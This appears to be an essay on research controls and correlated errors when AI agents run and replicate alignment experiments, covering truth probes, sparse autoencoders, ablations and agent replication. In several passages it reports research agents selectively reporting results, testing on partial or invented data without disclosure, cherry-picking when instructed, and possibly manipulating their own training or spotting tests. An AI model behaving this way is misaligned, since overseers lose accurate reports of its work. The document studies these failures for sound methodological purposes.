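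In the recommender audit, one method beat every baseline by a wide margin on the training and test files that its authors had shared. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that popular films were far more common in the test file than they would be under the random split the paper described. When they made their own random splits, the method placed 18% of the relevant films in its top 20, compared with 29% for the best simple baseline. The code of two other methods showed that their authors had used test scores to decide how long to train.

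AI reviewers are also more accurate when they see more than the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model check AI-run studies for four kinds of flaw, including leakage and selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time with only the final paper and 74% with the logs and code as well.

### Truth probes

A well-known dispute in alignment research turns on a missing control. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's internal activity for both versions and subtracts the average activity of all the "Yes"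 versions or all the "No" versions, so that the word itself matters less. It then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Neither term uses human labels. Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

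The CCS probe averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When misleading examples in the prompt reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the CCS probe stayed above 80%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed the explanation for these results in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the others. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the probe ignores whether the answers are true.

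The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether a film review was positive. With the ordinary prompts, CCS classified the reviews well, as Burns and colleagues had reported. With the extra words, its accuracy fell to chance, and many probes perfectly detected which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A standard statistical method that ignores the consistency conditions made similar predictions to CCS, which suggests that the conditions contributed little.

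Burns had anticipated one form of the objection, arguing that even if several features satisfy the conditions, there may be few enough to list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. They acknowledge that future methods could use more than consistency under negation, but expect that it will still be hard to tell a character's beliefs from the model's knowledge.

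Newer methods have had better results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched training on correct labels. It argues that they work because they favour sets of answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, which discourages overfitting. But the first paper also describes a case in which its method must fail. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing, since nothing would lead a model to connect the sun with quality.

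Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of the current methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look too good because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages. In one, political statements varied in both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods picked up the leaning even when prompted for accuracy. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or adding some training on easy labelled questions, helped only partly.

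The accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported has held up, but their explanation for it has not. These methods can work well when truth is the most prominent feature in the model's representations, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether it is on questions that people can't answer. The dispute also matters for AI-run research, because one high-scoring method in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study used a truth probe.

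### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have run several such controls on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to contracts might get the label "legal language". Researchers hoped that these features would reveal the concepts a model uses.

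Sensible labels could also arise because text has patterns that any network passes on. Researchers can test this with a language model whose weights are random. It has learned nothing, so its features should score badly on any measure of learned concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the metrics did not distinguish these features from a trained model's. A plausible reason is that even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a feature that responds to "banana" is easy to label. The result is stronger evidence against the metrics than against the autoencoders, because a trained model's features may still be better in ways the metrics don't measure. But a high score on these metrics is no longer good evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

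Other studies compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested them against ordinary probes for detecting concepts in a model's activity, including cases with little data or wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. *AxBench* (2025) tested steering, which means changing a model's internal activity so that its text involves a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple baselines.

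Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that this comparison had understated the autoencoders' performance. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. Critics of a method can evidently test a weak version of it, just as its supporters can test a weak baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal, and using labels does give up some of the method's original appeal, since autoencoders were supposed to find concepts without them.

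In another defence of sparse autoencoders, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that these benchmarks test the wrong use. A researcher can steer towards a known concept by writing a prompt or training a probe, but sparse autoencoders may be more valuable for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. This argument is reasonable and consistent with the benchmark results. However, a claim of discovery needs its own control, such as prompting a language model to list the concepts it finds in the same texts.

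### A procedure for choosing controls

These cases suggest that, before running the main experiment, an agent could list other explanations for the result it hopes to get. For each one, it could then look for an experiment in which that explanation and its own predict different numbers. Farquhar and colleagues did this with the words "Banana" and "Shed". A probe for truth should not respond to the words, while a probe for whatever is prominent should detect them. In the deception experiment, the agent claims that practice under pressure makes the model more honest.

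| Rival explanation | Control | Lie rate if the agent is right | Lie rate if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training on factual questions has this effect | Train on the same questions without pressure | About 42% | About 25% |
| Any fine-tuning has this effect | Train on 1,000 unrelated examples | About 42% | About 25% |
| The model learned the test facts | Test only on facts absent from training | About 25% | About 42% |
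| The model learned the test format | Rewrite the test items in a new format | About 25% | About 42% |

Training without pressure may also produce part of the effect. If it gives 33%, it accounts for 9 of the 17 points, and the pressure may account for the other 8. As with prompts, the control should match the main experiment in everything except the pressure. The agent should also run the "Answer honestly" prompt, which shows whether the fine-tuning is needed, though not why it works.

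Next, the agent sets a fixed tuning budget for each method. If a run takes half an hour, it might allow 50 settings for each training method, or 25 hours, and 50 wordings for the prompt. It chooses the best version of each method on one set of items and scores that version once on another set. Ideally, someone who wants the baseline to win should tune it.

Finally, the agent runs an ablation, removing the parts of its method one at a time. Melis and colleagues did this with their best LSTM. Removing one ordinary component, the sharing of word embeddings between input and output, raised its perplexity from 58.3 to 63.2. That is a much bigger difference than the one between the LSTM and NAS.

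Removing one part at a time can mislead when parts depend on each other. Removing variational dropout, a technique against overfitting, worsened this four-layer model's score by 6.2 points, but a smaller one-layer LSTM's by only 1.6. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, and the agent could wrongly conclude that neither matters. A method with five parts has 32 possible combinations, so if each run takes half an hour, the agent can test them all in 16 hours.

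### Whether research agents run controls unprompted

There is little direct evidence on how often agents do this without being told to, and it is mixed. Luo and colleagues tested two automated research systems on sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task they invented so that the models could not have seen it in training. To check for cheating, they gave 20% or 30% of the test items wrong labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, and anything well above that would suggest the system had used the test labels. Neither system used them, and neither deliberately picked flattering metrics or chose the datasets on which its own methods did best.

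Both systems sometimes tested on only part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. When they could choose 4 of 20 datasets, they tended to pick either the first few on the list or the easier ones, which had high published scores. They also used test scores to decide which experiments to report. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

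In their two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues used stronger agents in 2026 and told them to have other AI systems review their papers. When reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats to their existing findings instead of changing the design. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project. Disclosing a missing control in a caveat is honest, but it leaves the rival explanation untested.

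Most benchmarks give agents little reason to make their research sounder. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that most of them reward completing a task or getting an accurate answer, and only a minority test whether the research is sound. *AblationBench* (2025) is more relevant because it asks models to plan ablations for 83 published papers and compares the plans with the 230 ablations that the papers' authors ran. But it measures whether a model can plan an ablation when asked, not whether it would choose to run one. An agent on a leaderboard has a reason not to run controls, because they use computing time and can only weaken its result. A research team could counter this by giving a second agent the same budget and rewarding it for explaining away the first agent's result.

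## AI replicators that make the same mistakes

An agent rewarded for explaining away another agent's result can only point out flaws it notices. If both agents run on the same language model, they may overlook the same flaws. This also limits what people can learn when several agents repeat an experiment and agree.

Suppose ten agents each write their own version of the deception experiment, and all ten find that fine-tuning reduces lying. But agents running on copies of one model have identical weights, and even models from different companies learned from much of the same internet text and many of the same papers. All ten might count evasive answers as "not lying" because the papers they learned from usually do. Shared habits like this make a false claim more likely to pass every check, which lowers the 1/c ceiling on how much evidence repeated success can provide.

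### The effective number of replicators

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts n correlated checks into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two replicators. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. If each replicator's error has variance σ², the error of the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent replicators whose average would be equally precise.

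For ten replicators with an error correlation of 0.6, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Replicators | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

As n grows, the effective number of replicators approaches 1/r, so extra replicators soon add almost nothing. Reducing the correlation r helps much more. One agent and one person whose errors correlate at 0.2 have a slightly higher effective number than ten agents whose errors correlate at 0.6.

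The formula assumes that all replicators are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that errors average to zero over many experiments. The last assumption is the easiest to violate. If every replicator uses a judge that overstates honesty by five points, that constant error doesn't affect r, because correlation only measures how errors vary together.

The formula also gives little information about how often all the replicators are wrong at once. Suppose three replicators are each wrong on half of all claims, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the three are fully independent, they are all wrong on one claim in eight. Now suppose instead that all three are wrong on a quarter of claims, and that on each of the other three quarters a different replicator is the only one wrong. Each is still wrong half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all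 three are wrong together twice as often.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations between models' errors cannot determine how often a larger group fails together. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of this gap is uncertain because all the models failed together on only 17 problems.

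### Similar accuracy and similar errors

Two replicators that are each right about 90% of claims must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. A high rate of agreement may therefore show only that both are accurate. Suppose each gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 claims and gets 10 wrong:

| Claims both get wrong | Claims they agree on | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
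| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

The second replicator exposes all ten of the first replicator's errors in the top row and none in the bottom row, although it is equally accurate in both.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before research agents existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer uses the output that most of the programs produce. Some engineers also proposed using this method to simplify testing, by counting any output that two programs agreed on as correct. People who accept a finding because two agents agree are similarly treating agreement as evidence of correctness.

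*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once.

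Supporters of the method objected that better development practices would have prevented most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended, had reached the same conclusion. It added that programs can fail together without containing the same bug. Many of the faults behind the joint failures seemed unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs.

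Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Changing the agent system often didn't prevent shared failures. Among 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

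Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. Without that program, the single-program average is about 173. Voting was therefore very good at removing one program's unusual mistakes but much less effective against mistakes that programs shared.

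### How often language models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Looking only at these questions separates similar errors from similar accuracy. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages are not values of r, so they can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number.

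Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. This is a concern because researchers will want the most accurate models as replicators. Part of the pattern may be harmless, though, because if the answer key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake.

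Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. They reported that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites Goel and colleagues as also finding that a weak model supervises a strong one less well when the two give similar outputs. A replicator that is similar to the original agent may likewise correct few of its mistakes.

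Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, but the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The leaderboard results showed a different pattern for stronger models, possibly because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a program can fail in many ways. The 12 models did not include the leading models of 2026, so the trend may not extend to them.

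Repeated attempts by one strong model tended to fail on the same tests. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from one model.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

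*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

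None of these studies had agents replicate alignment experiments, so they don't measure r for that task. But they make it unreasonable to assume r is zero.

### Whether coding agents homogenize research

Agents could narrow research by all choosing the same methods, even if they make no errors. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* on the immigration survey that 73 human teams had already analysed. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

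For each pair of analyses, they took all the methodological choices that appeared in either one and calculated the share that appeared in both.

| Pair of analyses | Median share of choices in common |
|---|---|
| Two by human teams | about 45% |
| Two by Claude Code | about 45% |
| Two by Codex | 70% |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 55% |
| One by Claude Code, one by a human team | 38% |
| One by Codex, one by a human team | 45% |

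Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human teams', and it ran about three times as many per attempt. Codex matched the human teams in the number of analyses it ran, but the table shows that its analyses were much more alike, even though Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that it also matched human diversity. The two agents also made some of the same choices. For example, a quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries in their analyses, but each agent did so in at most 10% of its runs.

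The agents' estimates were close to the human ones for most outcomes. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the agents could have found the human teams' results on the web. The study also covers only one question and two agents. Its results are evidence against the fear that all agents will run the same analysis, but analyses with different methods can still share an error in the data.

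A shared instruction can also make agents agree. Alizadeh and colleagues told some agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 without that instruction, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex's count rose from 3 to 5. If the instructions for ten replicators hint at the desired result, they may agree for that reason alone.

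### The argument about alignment evidence

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that correlated errors are especially dangerous in alignment research. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful AI system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to judge it through proxies, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. They then combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk.

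It is easy to count the same evidence twice in that last step. Suppose ten papers each triple the odds that a new model has no hidden goals. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how language models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless. The combined estimate can be badly overconfident even if the uncertainty reported in each paper is accurate.

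Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may have this problem more than human research. Agents can share weights, training data and a reward model, and they inherit the biases of the reward model because it scores their answers during training. They can also produce far more papers, which makes it harder to trace what the papers have in common. Some dependencies won't show up when papers are compared two at a time, as in the example of the three replicators. Others can appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

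Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about what could go wrong, but they did not measure correlations between alignment papers. The experiments on language models support their premise that AI errors are correlated, but there is much less evidence that these errors are more correlated than human errors.

Human researchers share biases too, and the students of 1986 made overlapping mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues list the shared biases of human reviewers as a source of correlation, and describe how physicists long believed in the luminiferous ether, a substance that supposedly carried light. But they argue that later experiments can usually correct such errors in other sciences, while in alignment a dangerous system might be in use before anyone finds the mistake.

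Direct comparisons of human and AI errors are rare and hard to interpret. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for nine models. But Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each item, and drew the human panels from the same 100 people. An error that most of them shared would count as correct, which makes people look more independent than they are.

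One reason for optimism is that people can measure and change the correlation between agents. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, agents that started with different research directions were less likely to settle on similar ideas. A laboratory can also run an agent on hundreds of problems with known answers and record which ones it gets wrong, which would be hard to do with a scientific community.

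### Choosing more independent replicators

Using models from different companies may reduce shared mistakes only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it classified a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

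A short calculation explains why the improvement is so small. If two replicators each accept a false claim with probability p, the chance that both accept it is

p² + rp(1 − p)

If the original AI and the replicator are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, they are both wrong with probability p² + rp(1 − p). With p = 20% and r = 0.36, this is 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while lowering p to 15% with r still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate replicator from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family.

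Company names are a poor guide to whether replicators make independent mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each consisted of judges from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. It would be better to measure which replicators make different mistakes and choose those.

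Human replicators are probably the best addition to a group of agents. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI systems make "alien mistakes" that human reviewers won't recognize, such as a file name that reveals that a task is a test. But a person who builds a new experiment can avoid repeating such a mistake without recognizing it. If people and agents make different errors, a group that contains both will catch more of them than an equally large group of agents. People are slow and expensive, so a laboratory could reserve them for the findings that affect its most important decisions.

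Replicators can also work from the question without seeing the original design. An agent that receives a full description of the deception experiment will probably use MASK-style items and the same definition of a lie. One that receives only the question "Does practice under pressure make this model more honest?" has to choose its own measure, training data and baseline. It might give the model office work and count how often the model falsely reports success. If this agent also finds an improvement, the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of the original test.

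A disagreement would be harder to interpret if replicators received only the question, because the two agents may have measured different things. A team could therefore give some replicators the full description and others only the question. The replicators should not read one another's reports, since Gao and Xiao's agents converged largely by imitation. Even isolated agents can make the same choices, as they did in the repeated project at Arcadia Impact, so assigning each replicator a different type of evidence would also help.

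### Testing replicators with planted errors

The most direct way to measure shared blind spots is to give replicators experiments whose conclusions are false for a known reason. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. The exercise is still only a proposal, but it could be adapted to test replicators.

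Suppose a team prepares 40 experiments, each with one planted error that produces a false result. The errors might include training facts that also appear in the test, a judge that prefers long replies, or an old method that nobody tuned. A replicator misses an error if it confirms the false result. Suppose also that replicators A and B run on the same model, C is a person, and each misses 10 errors.

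| Pair | Errors both miss | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.20 | 1.7 |

Replicators A, B and C are equally accurate, but adding B to A exposes only two more errors, while adding C to A exposes seven. The team should then look at which errors each one missed. If A and B both missed every judge that preferred long replies, the team could require every replication to compare replies of equal length.

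The planted errors must be in something the replicators will use, such as the written description, a shared dataset or the judge. A bug in the original script tests nothing if the replicators write their own code. The team should also include sound experiments, because a replicator that rejects everything will catch every planted error. With only 40 errors, the correlations are rough. People can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and agents might recognize the exercise as a test and work more carefully than usual.

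Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for cases where nobody knows the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Applied to the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It can't catch cases where both models consistently accept only the false claim.

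A team could adapt this to replication by writing two versions of the instructions, one stating that fine-tuning reduces lying and the other that it increases lying. The team would give each version to a separate copy of each replicator, with the same model and test items. If two replicators confirm whichever version they receive, both are following the instructions instead of the data, and their agreement is not evidence for the finding.
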